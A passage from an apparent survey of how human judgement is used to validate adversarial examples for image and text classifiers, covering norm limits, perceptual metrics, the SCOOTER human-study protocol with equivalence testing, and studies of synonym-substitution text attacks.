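Data augmentation, which varies the training pictures in ways that should not affect the answer, is one way to stop a network from relying on such features. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against an attack that first rotated and shifted each digit slightly and then changed its pixels by up to ε. These networks agreed with people on the altered digits more often than networks trained without the rotations and shifts. It also became harder to train a network to be robust at large ε, as it should if large changes alter the labels. But the networks trained with large ε still agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did.

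### People also misread altered colour pictures

Small changes can mislead people about photographs too. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 pictures. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, one group saw unaltered pictures, a second saw pictures altered to fool the network without misleading people, and a third saw pictures altered to mislead both. Within each experiment, both kinds of alteration had the same size limit.

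Sharif and colleagues made the attacks differ by using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the local patterns in two pictures. The first attack kept SSIM high and the second kept it low.

| Size of the change | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct when the attack targeted only the network | Correct when the attack also targeted people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |
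| Euclidean length of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |

The size of the change cannot explain the difference between the last two columns. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, people's accuracy fell by 12 percentage points with one attack and 55 with the other.

These changes were much larger than current benchmarks allow. An ℓ∞ change of 0.1 is about 25 colour steps, compared with the usual 8, and a Euclidean length of 6 is twelve times the usual 0.5. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people at lower limits. Their experiment shows that a limit on the norm can fail to keep an image acceptable to people, but it does not show that 8/255 is too large.

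### The case for small limits

The natural response is to keep ε small. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) propose an alternative to norms in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, but grant that norms are a sensible starting point. Norms are easy to compute and work for any task, and an attack can quickly trim a change that exceeds the limit. Anyone who repeats the test can use exactly the same limit. If ε is well below ε*(x) for every seed, no permitted change can turn a horse into a dog, so reusing the seed's label is safe as long as the pictures stay readable.

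Nobody can compute ε*(x), because finding the smallest change that would make people relabel a picture means considering every possible change. If people give an altered picture a new label, ε*(x) is at most the size of that change. But if they keep the old label for a thousand altered pictures, another change of the same size might still make them choose a new one. How safe a limit looks therefore depends on how thoroughly someone has searched for such changes.

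*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that small changes found using ordinary networks hardly affected people's labels. Using networks trained to be robust, researchers found changes within the same range that strongly altered what people saw and could steer them towards a category chosen in advance. A limit may therefore seem safe while networks are weak and stop seeming safe as they improve, even though ε*(x) has stayed the same. The horse that Bartoldson and colleagues' network turned into a dog at 8/255 fits this pattern.

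Training with even a small limit can also make a network's answers less like people's. Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST networks with limits ε from 0 to 0.4, then compared the networks' answers on the altered digits with people's. The larger the ε, the less often a network agreed with people. Even networks that were robust only to changes below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did.

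This insensitivity also extended beyond the limit used in training. A network trained at ε = 0.2 was worse than an ordinary one on digits altered by 0.3 or more. Robustness did not extend beyond the limit, and a network trained at 0.3 had a robust accuracy of 92% at 0.3 but only 7% at 0.4.

Despite this finding, small limits are still useful for finding faults. If a change of 0.1 leaves the label alone, a network that fails on it has made a mistake. But the finding means that training within a safe limit can make a network worse at detecting changes outside it that do alter the label, and a test that stays within the limit will not reveal this. It is less clear how far the result applies beyond MNIST, since it rests on a few dozen altered digits. Tramèr and colleagues expected the same trade-off to appear in harder tasks once networks became robust enough.

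A recent experiment on colour pictures does not settle the matter. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reversed the usual attack by making changes of at least a certain size that left the network's answer the same. With the largest changes to CIFAR-10 pictures, the network still returned the original label every time, while a second network not used in the attack recognised only 48.5% of them. A pilot study with five people also found a gap between people and the network. Adversarial training did not prevent the attack, but the attack already worked almost every time on ordinary networks, so the experiment could not show whether adversarial training made them more vulnerable. Many of the pictures had also become coloured noise, which people would call unreadable rather than give a new label.

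### Limits based on perception

Some researchers have replaced pixel norms with measures meant to reflect what people see, such as LPIPS, which compares a neural network's internal activations for two pictures. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) studied seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths, and found that LPIPS distances correlated strongly (r = 0.94) with how easily people could perceive the changes. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) had found in a behavioural study that SSIM and distances based on deep networks did not fit human perception. These results could both be right, since a measure may rank kinds of attack well and still misjudge individual pictures. However, LPIPS was validated against whether people notice a change, not whether they would change the label.

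Measures that use neural networks can also be attacked. DreamSim is a newer measure trained on people's judgements of similarity. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that the versions of DreamSim built on a single network had a robust accuracy close to zero, while measures built on robust networks scored much higher. If a limit relies on a measure that is easy to fool, an attack could search for a picture that the measure rates as close to the seed but people see as something else.

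Recent papers often keep the pixel limit and report perceptual measures alongside it. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) uses an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and reports an average LPIPS distance of 0.067, compared with 0.074 for cropping two pixels from a picture and resizing it, and 0.006 for saving it again as a high-quality JPEG. The paper describes the changes as small but does not claim that they are invisible. This is sensible, because *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) found that people were poor at detecting very small changes but much better with larger ones, and suggests that changes of 8/255 may be too easy to notice. Neither result shows how often such changes alter the label.

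### Limits that depend on the picture

Sharif and colleagues suggested giving each picture its own limit, but pointed out that this would need either an automatic method or human feedback on every picture. Muthukumar and colleagues offer an automatic method, called projected displacement, that also considers the direction of a change. In one of their examples, noise, motion blur and stronger colours can each change a photograph of a rose hip by an ℓ∞ distance of 240/255 and still leave a recognisable rose hip, while another change of the same size turns it into something else. No limit ε on that distance can therefore allow the first three changes and exclude the last.

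Their method measures how far a change moves a picture towards pictures of other classes. Let x̃ be a reference picture with a different label from the seed x, and let u be the direction from x to x̃, scaled to length 1. The size of a change δ is then

$$d(x,\delta) = \max_{\tilde{x}} \frac{\max(\langle \delta, u\rangle, 0)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\|\tilde{x}-x\|_2}$$

The term ⟨δ, u⟩ is the distance that δ moves the seed in the direction of x̃. If δ moves the seed exactly halfway to x̃, the fraction for that reference picture is 1, which is the limit Muthukumar and colleagues recommend. Random noise does not point towards any particular picture, so even a lot of it can have a small d. For ImageNet, Muthukumar and colleagues use 50 reference pictures per class.

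The halfway point is a guess at where the true label changes. Muthukumar and colleagues also define an exact version, which uses the point in each direction where the true label first changes. They prove that the true label never changes within a limit of 1 under this version. But finding those points requires knowing the true label of every possible picture, which is the same difficulty as in Tramèr and colleagues' lemma.

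To test the practical version, they applied 30 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and compression, at five strengths each to 5,000 ImageNet pictures, and treated these changes as safe. For unsafe changes, they used the difference between two photographs of different classes. Projected displacement and DreamSim could both separate most of the safe changes from the unsafe ones, but the ℓ∞ norm could not.

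This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. Replacing one photograph with another is a much cruder change than altering a horse until it looks like a dog. Muthukumar and colleagues also assumed that the corruptions preserved the labels, and they checked examples by eye, not with a panel of people. The experiment therefore does not show whether the method would catch the subtle changes that cause trouble in robustness tests.

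Muthukumar and colleagues also retested six networks from RobustBench at an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255, with and without the additional limit on projected displacement. The additional limit raised the robust accuracy of the best network from 25% to 32%. It raised that of the last-placed network from 4% to 17%, which moved it up to fifth place. Some of this increase may come from excluding changes that alter the label. But they ran the standard attack first and then trimmed its results to fit the new limit, and they note that an attack designed for that limit would often give lower accuracy.

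## Running a study with people on altered images

No norm or perceptual measure reliably separates the changes people would accept from those they would not, so at some point a tester has to ask people. Fazlija and colleagues reviewed papers on attacks that are not limited by a norm. Many of the papers either did not check how the altered pictures looked or relied on automatic measures. Others asked people but left out details that readers need to trust the answers, such as who took part and how the researchers dealt with careless participants. SCOOTER, a protocol that Fazlija and colleagues revised in 2026, sets out each step of such a study and comes with software for showing the pictures and analysing the ratings. They used it to test whether people notice the changes made by six attacks, with a separate study for each attack and 346 participants in total.

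### Finding people who can do the task

Participants come from Prolific, a website where people take part in paid research. A session takes about 18 minutes and pays £2.70, or £9 an hour. Prolific offers it only to people who say they are fluent in English and not colour-blind, and they must use a laptop or desktop computer.

People's self-reports may be wrong, so the session begins with a colour-vision test. Participants look at five pictures made of coloured dots, four of which hide a digit, and a single mistake ends the session. The test is needed because several of the attacks change only colours, and a colour-blind participant might miss the changes. It also catches people who are not paying attention. Many of those who failed gave a wrong answer for the fifth picture, where the right answer was "I don't see a digit".

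Next, the instructions explain what counts as a modification, such as a filter, a recoloured area, an added object or unusually sharp edges. They also warn that the real photographs date from the early 2000s and may look dull or yellowish. Participants then see six pairs of pictures and must pick the modified one in at least five. Someone guessing at random would have a 7 in 64 chance of passing, or about 11%. Fazlija and colleagues edited these practice pictures by hand instead of using any of the attacks, so that participants would not learn to recognise the marks of a particular attack.

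These checks remove a lot of people. For the first study, Fazlija and colleagues invited 128 people. The colour test removed 17, the practice pairs 16 and later attention checks 5. Another 16 dropped out for other reasons, such as technical problems, leaving 74.

### Rating the pictures

Each participant rates 106 pictures. Fifty are unaltered photographs, fifty were produced by the attack under study, and six are attention checks. The software draws the first two groups at random from a large pool, so two participants rarely see the same set, and a participant may see an altered picture without its original. Answers run from "definitely modified" (−2) through "unsure" (0) to "definitely real" (+2), which separates mild suspicion from certainty in a way that a yes-or-no question would not.

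Three of the six attention checks are photographs so heavily corrupted that nobody who looked at them could think they were real. The other three contain a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Anyone who fails two or more checks is excluded and paid less. After the first studies, Fazlija and colleagues also recommended excluding people who average 2.5 seconds or less per picture, or who give the same answer eleven or more times in a row.

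Careless answers are a bigger problem here than in most experiments because they make an attack's changes seem more acceptable than they are. Suppose the true difference between unaltered and altered pictures is 0.24 points, just over the tolerance of 0.2. If a fifth of the participants click at random, their answers show no difference on average, and the measured difference shrinks to about 0.19. The attack then wrongly appears to meet the requirement.

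The exact exclusion rules made little difference in these studies. When Fazlija and colleagues tried many stricter combinations on the first three studies, the average changed by about 0.015 points for altered pictures and about 0.04 for unaltered ones. These changes are negligible when the two averages differ by 2 points, but they would matter more for an attack close to the limit, since 0.04 is a fifth of the tolerance.

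### Why finding no difference is not enough

An ordinary statistical test starts by assuming that people rate unaltered and altered pictures the same on average. If the p-value is below 0.05, a difference at least as large as the observed one would be unlikely under that assumption. A higher p-value means only that the data are compatible with no difference, and they may also be compatible with a large one. A study with very few participants can find "no significant difference" even when people do notice an attack, so this result does not prove that the attack goes unnoticed.

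To show that two averages are close, the test has to start from the opposite assumption. Fazlija and colleagues use a procedure called two one-sided tests. Let d be the average rating of unaltered pictures minus the average rating of altered ones. The starting assumption is that d is below −0.2 or above 0.2, and the data must refute both possibilities. With d̂ as the measured difference and SE as its standard error, which expresses how uncertain that measurement is, the two test statistics are

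$$t_L = \frac{\hat d + 0.2}{SE}, \qquad t_U = \frac{\hat d - 0.2}{SE}$$

The pictures count as equivalent only if both p-values are under 0.05, which requires t_L to be far enough above zero and t_U far enough below it. Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval for d must lie entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. The standard error comes from a statistical model that allows for differences in how suspicious participants are and how odd the photographs look.

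The invented results below show how the two kinds of test can disagree.

| Measured difference | 90% confidence interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.03 to 0.13 | No difference found | Equivalent |
| 0.10 | −0.39 to 0.59 | No difference found | Not shown; the study is too small to tell |
| 0.12 | 0.07 to 0.17 | Difference found | Equivalent, since the difference is within the tolerance |

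For a real case, take AdvPP, the attack that came closest of the six. Unaltered photographs averaged 0.587 and altered ones −0.519, so

$$\hat d = 0.587 - (-0.519) = 1.106$$

This is 1.306 above the lower limit of −0.2, so the first test rules out that people found the altered pictures more convincing than the real ones by more than the tolerance (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻²³). To pass the second test, it also had to be clearly below the upper limit, but it is 0.906 above it. AdvPP therefore fails (p = 1.000).

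A study can fail an equivalence test because it is too small, even if people did not notice the changes. Here, however, the one-sided p-value rounds to 1.000, so the same test run in the other direction would give a p-value below 0.001. This is strong evidence that the true difference is more than 0.2.

The tolerance of 0.2 has a less solid basis. Fazlija and colleagues simulated 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of the first three studies and measured how much the average rating of unaltered photographs varied. In the study where it varied most, it ranged from 0.75 to 1.11, at most about 0.19 from the average of 0.92 across all participants. The tolerance therefore reflects how much ratings of real photographs depend on who takes part, not how large a difference would matter to someone relying on the pictures. The simulated groups also came from pools of only 61 to 74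 people, so they shared many members and were bound to have similar averages. These weaknesses don't change the verdicts, since all six attacks would have failed even with a tolerance of 1.

### What people noticed

Three of the attacks change colours. The other three use a diffusion model, an image generator that builds a picture by gradually removing noise. All six targeted the same network. The last column gives the share of 2,966 photographs for which each attack changed the network's answer.

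| Attack | Typical change | Unaltered, mean | Altered, mean | Difference | Fooled the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Sharper edges, deformed background | 0.587 | −0.519 | 1.106 | 8% |
| ACA | A new picture, with the main object rather abstract | 0.715 | −1.155 | 1.870 | 43% |
| SemanticAdv | Shifted colours, often greyish | 0.921 | −1.063 | 1.984 | 14% |
| DiffAttack | Altered background edges, overly smooth textures | 1.000 | −1.386 | 2.386 | 45% |
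| cAdv | Distinct patches of colour | 0.919 | −1.674 | 2.593 | 31% |
| Natural Color Fool | Strong colours across the picture | 1.029 | −1.687 | 2.716 | 92% |

None of the six passed, although earlier papers had presented such attacks as imperceptible. A seventh study tested an attack designed to fool networks the attacker cannot inspect. This attack had the smallest difference, 1.006, but it also failed. It fooled the network on only 108 of the 2,966 photographs.

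Every study needs its own ratings of unaltered photographs, because these ratings vary with the attack being tested. They averaged between 0.9 and 1.03 alongside the four more obvious attacks, but only 0.59 alongside AdvPP. When the changes were subtle, people became suspicious of the real photographs too, and sessions took about 23 minutes instead of 18 or 19. The average rating for altered pictures can therefore mislead on its own. By that measure, SemanticAdv looks slightly more convincing than ACA, but ACA's ratings are closer to those of the real photographs in its own study.

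AdvPP's first place should also be treated with some caution. Participants rated only pictures that had fooled the network, and AdvPP had 241 of those, while Natural Color Fool had more than 2,700. Those 241 may come from photographs that needed unusually little change to fool the network. A fairer comparison would use only photographs on which every attack succeeded.

One feature of the design probably made the changes easier to notice than they would be elsewhere. The targeted network had been through adversarial training to resist small changes, so the attacks may have had to make larger ones. Fazlija and colleagues suggest this as one reason why their pictures look more heavily altered than the examples in the attacks' own papers. They also found almost no relationship between how many of four other networks a picture fooled and how easy it was to spot. That result does not show how visible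 the changes would be if the attacks had targeted a weaker network from the start.

Second, participants were looking for modifications. The advertisement read "How good are you at detecting modified images?", the practice pairs trained them to spot changes, and a leaderboard rewarded correct answers. A person scrolling past the same pictures would notice fewer modifications.

Participants also never said what the pictures showed, so these results are not evidence that any label changed. Participants were instructed to count a photograph as modified even if it had only been turned grey. A picture that everyone rated "definitely modified" may therefore still be a good test for a tester who reuses the seed image's label.

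### Cheaper stand-ins for participants

One SCOOTER study costs about £215 ($293), of which £135 goes to the 50 people who complete it. Fazlija and colleagues therefore tried giving the same task to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret pictures. It rated one picture at a time, following a prompt adapted from the participants' instructions. Rating 2,966 pictures this way would cost about $4.90.

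GPT-4o gave a positive rating to 96% of the unaltered photographs. For four of the attacks, it gave a negative rating to between 89% and 95% of the altered pictures, but the figure was only 61% for ACA and 29% for AdvPP. It rated most AdvPP pictures as probably real, and its average rating for them was 0.50, compared with −0.52 from people. A researcher can therefore use GPT-4o to reject an attack but not to approve one. If it flags nearly every picture, the researcher can save the £215. If it does not, people may still see what it missed, so those attacks are the most worth testing. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do better.

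Standard measures of image quality did worse. Fazlija and colleagues compared people's ratings of individual pictures with 15 measures that score an altered picture against its original, including SSIM and LPIPS. TOPIQ, which uses a neural network to estimate quality, did best overall. Its rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.46 for SemanticAdv but 0.27 or lower for the other five attacks, including a slightly negative correlation for cAdv.

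Some of this disagreement arises because the human ratings are unreliable. The 61 participants in the Natural Color Fool study gave 3,050 ratings to 1,839 altered pictures, fewer than two per picture. An average of two people's opinions is so unreliable that even a perfect measure could not match it closely. But the pictures from AdvPP had about ten ratings each, and TOPIQ's correlation with those ratings was only 0.10, so unreliable ratings cannot fully explain the disagreement.

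A combined ranking based on eight automatic measures was almost the reverse of people's ranking, with Natural Color Fool first and AdvPP and ACA last. Most of these measures compare all of an attack's pictures with all the unaltered ones, which probably gives a better score to an attack that succeeded on nearly every photograph than to one that succeeded on 241. The Fréchet distance, a popular measure of this kind (lower is better), was 147 for Natural Color Fool and 1,865 for AdvPP.

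### The same attacks under a different question

Zhang and colleagues, whose attack generates new pictures of a particular object or animal, also ran a study with people, but asked whether the altered picture still showed the same object or animal. They compared their attack with four of the six attacks above. A higher score in the last column means more of the pictures still did.

| Attack | Difference in "modified" ratings, Fazlija and colleagues | "Same item" score, Zhang and colleagues |
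|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 1.106 | 0.804 |
| ACA | 1.870 | 0.281 |
| DiffAttack | 2.386 | 0.758 |
| Natural Color Fool | 2.716 | 0.186 |

People noticed DiffAttack's changes more than ACA's, but were much more likely to say that DiffAttack's pictures still showed the same item. This is expected because ACA draws a new picture. The comparison is rough, since the two teams used different photographs, and Zhang and colleagues attacked a different network and required it to give one particular wrong answer. Still, a paper could make either attack look better by choosing which question to ask people.

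Asking about the "same item" can also be stricter than asking for a label. Natural Color Fool only recolours a picture, so its low score may mean that people did not count a red version of a blue backpack as the same item, though they would probably still have called it a backpack. A study can ask for the label first and about modifications afterwards, so that the second question doesn't make people suspicious of the pictures while they are labelling them.

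### Answer options and numbers of raters

When a study asks people to label images, the results still depend on which labels it offers. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) laid a pattern of coloured polygons over photographs. They asked six people to choose among ten very different classes, with no time limit. There were 25 pictures at each strength, which gives 150 answers. The networks classified a much larger set of pictures from the same ten classes.

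| Opacity of the pattern (out of 255) | People | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 trained on such patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 64 | 97.3% | 89.3% | 99.1% |
| 96 | 96.0% | 52.1% | 97.4% |
| 128 | 93.3% | 26.2% | 87.2% |

Nobody could answer "cannot tell", so some of the correct answers may be guesses. If people guess blindly in a fraction u of cases among k options, and are right in all the others, their accuracy is

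$$a = 1 - u + \frac{u}{k}$$

With ten options, an accuracy of 93.3% corresponds to guessing in about 7.4% of cases. The correction is small here, but with only two options the same accuracy would correspond to guessing in more than 13% of cases.

Six people are enough to show that most of the pictures remained recognisable and that the ordinary ResNet-50 was making real mistakes, but too few for close comparisons. If all six saw the same 25 pictures, a single unreadable picture could lower people's score by 4 percentage points. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that people were more robust than the networks at every strength, but the specially trained network scored higher than people at opacities of 64 and 96. Those differences are under 2 points, so they do not show that the network was better either. With five people, as in Borji's pilot study, one changed answer moves the result for a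 picture by 20 points.

A very large number of pictures does not solve this problem. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues, September 2026) reports a study of 5,400 altered pictures. The attack adds a second object to the background, which gives the network something to respond to and leaves the main subject mostly intact. Three people looked at every picture without knowing which version of the attack had produced it or how the network had classified it. They chose the "primary subject" from four options in random order: the real subject, the attack's target class and two unrelated classes. The majority chose the real subject for 5,398 pictures, or 99.96%.

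The answer options made the task easy. "Teapot" is still the best answer for a badly distorted teapot when the alternatives are a castle, a zebra and a whistle, and participants could not say that the picture no longer looked like a teapot. The pictures also showed only 20 different subjects, so each participant saw each subject 270 times. By the end, they could probably have recognised the teapot from a fragment. Jiang and colleagues do not report any attention checks or unaltered pictures that would show how much the options and the repetition helped.

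The wording of the question matters even more. In a third of the pictures, the attack deliberately put the target object in the background, for example a castle behind the teapot. If the network answers "castle", it may have named something that is really there. People agreed that the teapot was the main subject, which is what Jiang and colleagues wanted to know, but they might also have said yes if asked whether the picture showed a castle. The result supports the claim that the teapot was the most prominent object, but it is much weaker evidence that the network's answer was wrong.

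SCOOTER spreads 50 or more people over many pictures, which gives a good average for an attack but sometimes only one or two opinions on a picture. Jiang and colleagues collected three opinions on every picture, enough for a vote, but all from the same three people. Judging individual pictures, for instance to remove invalid ones from a test set, requires several raters per picture and a rule for combining their votes.

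### Common faults and their traces

Many faults in a study are visible in the individual answers but not in the averages. Fazlija and colleagues published their participants' more than 34,000 ratings, so other researchers can look for such faults.

| Fault | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| Careless participants | Very short answer times, long runs of one answer, and similar averages for real photographs and obvious fakes |
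| A screening question that people misread | Most failures fall on one item, such as the dot picture without a digit |
| No unaltered pictures | Each attack has a single average, with nothing from the same session to compare it with |
| An ordinary test used to claim equivalence | A p-value above 0.05 with no stated tolerance, and a wide confidence interval or none |
| No "cannot tell" option | On unreadable pictures, answers scatter across the classes and accuracy settles near 1/k instead of zero |
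| Wrong options that are easy to rule out | Accuracy stays near 100% however strong the change |
| The same subjects shown again and again | Answers become faster and more accurate during the session |
| Repeated answers counted as independent | Errors cluster on a few pictures or people, while the confidence interval is as narrow as if every answer came from someone new |
| Different photographs for each attack | The number of altered pictures varies widely between attacks, and the ranking changes when only shared photographs count |
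| A question that does not match the criterion | Attacks change places when people answer a second question about the same pictures |

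## Judging altered text

Unlike subtler changes to pictures, every edit to a sentence is visible beside the original, so acceptability depends on what the edit does. Changing a single word can reverse the meaning. One attack changed a film review from "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable". The classifier's label changed from negative to positive, and a reader's judgment could reasonably change too.

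Studies of altered text tend either to show people the original and altered versions and ask whether they mean the same thing, or to show only the altered version and ask people to label it. The two methods can give quite different results, even for the same attack.

### Asking whether the meaning is the same

Morris and colleagues tested two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier gives the wrong answer. They took 100 successful alterations for each combination of attack and dataset, and paid ten online workers to judge each alteration. The workers saw the original and altered passages side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

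Earlier studies had often asked people how "similar" the two texts were. Amazon Mechanical Turk, the website where Morris and colleagues found their workers, has a ready-made form for that question. But people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the remaining word changes the meaning. The two versions of the film review above are very similar in this sense. Asking about similarity therefore makes attacks that swap a few words look better than they are.

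Morris and colleagues proposed that an alteration preserves meaning if people agree on average that it does, which is a rating of at least 4. TextFooler and GeneticAttack were both supposed to preserve meaning, but people were roughly undecided about TextFooler's alterations, with an average rating of 3.28, and leaned towards disagreeing about GeneticAttack's, with an average of 2.70. In one alteration, TextFooler changed a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

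The workers also disagreed with each other. On average, only about five of the ten chose the most popular of the five options for a pair. An average of 3.28 can therefore reflect quite different opinions of the same text.

### Tightening the attack until people agree

Attacks like TextFooler already check meaning automatically. A program represents each word or sentence as a vector, a list of numbers, and compares two vectors u and v by their cosine similarity:

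$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. An attack such as TextFooler accepts a replacement only if the similarity is above a threshold. TextFooler's threshold for words was 0.5, which nobody had calibrated against human judgement.

Morris and colleagues set new thresholds by asking people. They chose a threshold of 0.9 for words after showing workers pairs of words and asking whether replacing one with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. For whole sentences, they generated altered texts at five thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had ten people rate each of 100 texts per threshold. At 0.98, people on average agreed that the meaning was the same. The resulting attack, TFAdjusted, uses TextFooler's search method with these thresholds and a grammar checker.

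| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Attack success, TextFooler | Attack success, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (reviews of businesses) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (single sentences from film reviews) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The success rate fell from over 80% to under 20% on all three datasets, and by similar amounts on two others where the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The threshold for words caused most of the drop. Removing it raised the success rate to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar checker raised it by less than 2 percentage points.

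Morris and colleagues conclude that language classifiers are fairly robust to synonym attacks that really preserve meaning and grammar. The evidence supports this for the attacks they tried, but it does not show that every alteration the thresholds removed was bad, because the thresholds match people's judgement only on average. In a published sample of ten attempts, TFAdjusted could not use TextFooler's change from "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which many readers would probably accept. It did allow "some clever bits" to become "some clever traits", which is odd English.

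The thresholds also changed how two attacks compared. TextFooler's developers had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's, but that lead came from accepting worse alterations. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same constraints, GeneticAttack's succeeded more often, at 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose constraints and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones.

Stricter judgement also leaves fewer examples for adversarial training. From the 9,595 training texts in MR, TextFooler produced 7,382 altered ones and TFAdjusted only 825. Adding TextFooler's examples to the training data lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, while adding TFAdjusted's raised it slightly. Quality may not be the only reason for this difference, since the two sets differ so much in size. Neither set made the classifier significantly more robust. TextFooler's developers had reported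 a gain, but Morris and colleagues found results varied a lot between training runs and suspect the gain came from a single lucky run.

### Asking readers for the label

Dyrmishi and colleagues asked 378 people about texts from nine attacks that replace words. Most earlier studies had used fewer than ten people and tested only the attack the researchers were proposing. The texts were reviews of at most 50 words, and all the altered ones had fooled a sentiment classifier.

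The questionnaire had three parts. In the first, each participant read five altered and five unaltered reviews in random order, and never both versions of the same review. They labelled each one positive or negative, said whether it was grammatical, rated its clarity, and decided whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. If they suspected a computer, they marked the words they thought it had changed. In the second part, they were told how many words to look for in four more altered reviews. In the third part, they saw those four reviews beside the originals for the first time and said whether the changes had introduced grammatical errors and preserved the meaning.

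Someone who has just read the original text already knows the intended label. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked for the label first and showed only the altered text, so they measured what a reader would understand without that knowledge.

Participants gave the dataset's label to 71.86% of the altered reviews and 88.78% of the unaltered ones. They judged 60.33% of the altered reviews to be computer-altered, but also 21.43% of the unaltered ones. Morris and colleagues had earlier found similar rates. Their workers judged 57% of TextFooler's sentences and 19% of the original sentences to be computer-altered.

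The overall averages hide large differences between attacks.

| Attack | Given the original label | Judged computer-altered | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
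| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| *Unaltered reviews* | 88.78% | 21.43% | – |

For the first four attacks, the share of correct labels did not differ significantly from the share for unaltered reviews. The order among these four means little because the figures for IGA and FGA come from only about 90 and 100 answers.

BAE and CLARE kept the original label least often, although people suspected their texts less often than those of most other attacks. Both use a language model to suggest words that fit the context. "Terrible" fits "the service was ..." just as well as "wonderful" does, so the new sentence can read smoothly and mean the opposite. A tester who checked only whether the texts looked natural would prefer these two attacks to Kuleshov's, which kept the label far more often.

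Judgments of TextFooler's changes depend on what people are asked. Morris and colleagues' workers were undecided whether the changes preserved meaning, yet Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants labelled the altered reviews almost as accurately as unaltered ones. Both results can be right, since keeping the label is usually easier than keeping the meaning. TextFooler's alterations are therefore mostly usable for a tester who reuses the seed's label, but not for one who needs the same meaning.

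Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of words changed in a review and whether people gave it the right label, although reviews with more changes looked more suspicious and less clear. They sampled reviews across a range of change sizes, so the overall 71.86% describes their sample and may not match what the attacks would produce without that selection.

Automatic grammar checking is unreliable too. LanguageTool, the grammar checker that Morris and colleagues used, found errors in 17.7% of the altered reviews, while people said the changes had introduced errors in 40.6%. LanguageTool found no new errors in TFAdjusted's texts, but readers might still find some.

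### How many labels the attacks changed

It would be easy to conclude from these figures that 28% of the altered reviews were invalid, since people gave 28.14% of them the wrong label. But people also gave the wrong label to 11.22% of the unaltered reviews. Some short reviews are ambiguous, some dataset labels are probably wrong, and participants make mistakes. The altered reviews would have had such errors without any attack, so the excess is

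$$28.14 - 11.22 = 16.92$$

or about 17 percentage points.

This is the number of extra wrong answers per hundred, which is not quite the number of spoiled reviews. Participants had to choose between positive and negative, so some of their answers to a spoiled review would match the original label by accident. Suppose the attacks reversed the meaning of a share v of the reviews and left the rest as clear as before. Let e be the error rate on unaltered reviews and m the rate on altered ones. If people misread a reversed review as often as any other, then

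$$m = (1-v)\,e + v\,(1-e), \qquad v = \frac{m-e}{1-2e} = \frac{0.1692}{0.7756} \approx 22\%$$

Now suppose instead that the attacks made a share u of the reviews meaningless, and that people guessed:

$$m = (1-u)\,e + \frac{u}{2}, \qquad u = \frac{m-e}{0.5-e} = \frac{0.1692}{0.3878} \approx 44\%$$

The same answers could therefore come from 22% of the reviews being reversed, 44% being meaningless, or some mixture of the two. A "cannot tell" option would have helped to separate these cases, especially for BAE and CLARE. Their 55.4% is close to what guessing would give, but it could also come from a mixture of clearly reversed and clearly unchanged reviews.

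### Filtering a benchmark by hand

*Adversarial GLUE* (2021) used people's answers to remove bad examples from its test set, an altered version of GLUE. GLUE is a collection of language tasks that include classifying sentiment, recognizing paraphrases and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators had to qualify first, and a further test on 100 unaltered examples per task showed that they understood the tasks.

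Before annotators saw the altered examples, an automatic stage removed about 60–80% of them because they did not fool other models or because too many words had changed. The benchmark's creators then dropped about 50–70% of the examples that annotators labelled. About 30–40% were dropped because annotators did not agree well enough on a label, and another 20–30% because the agreed label was no longer the original one.

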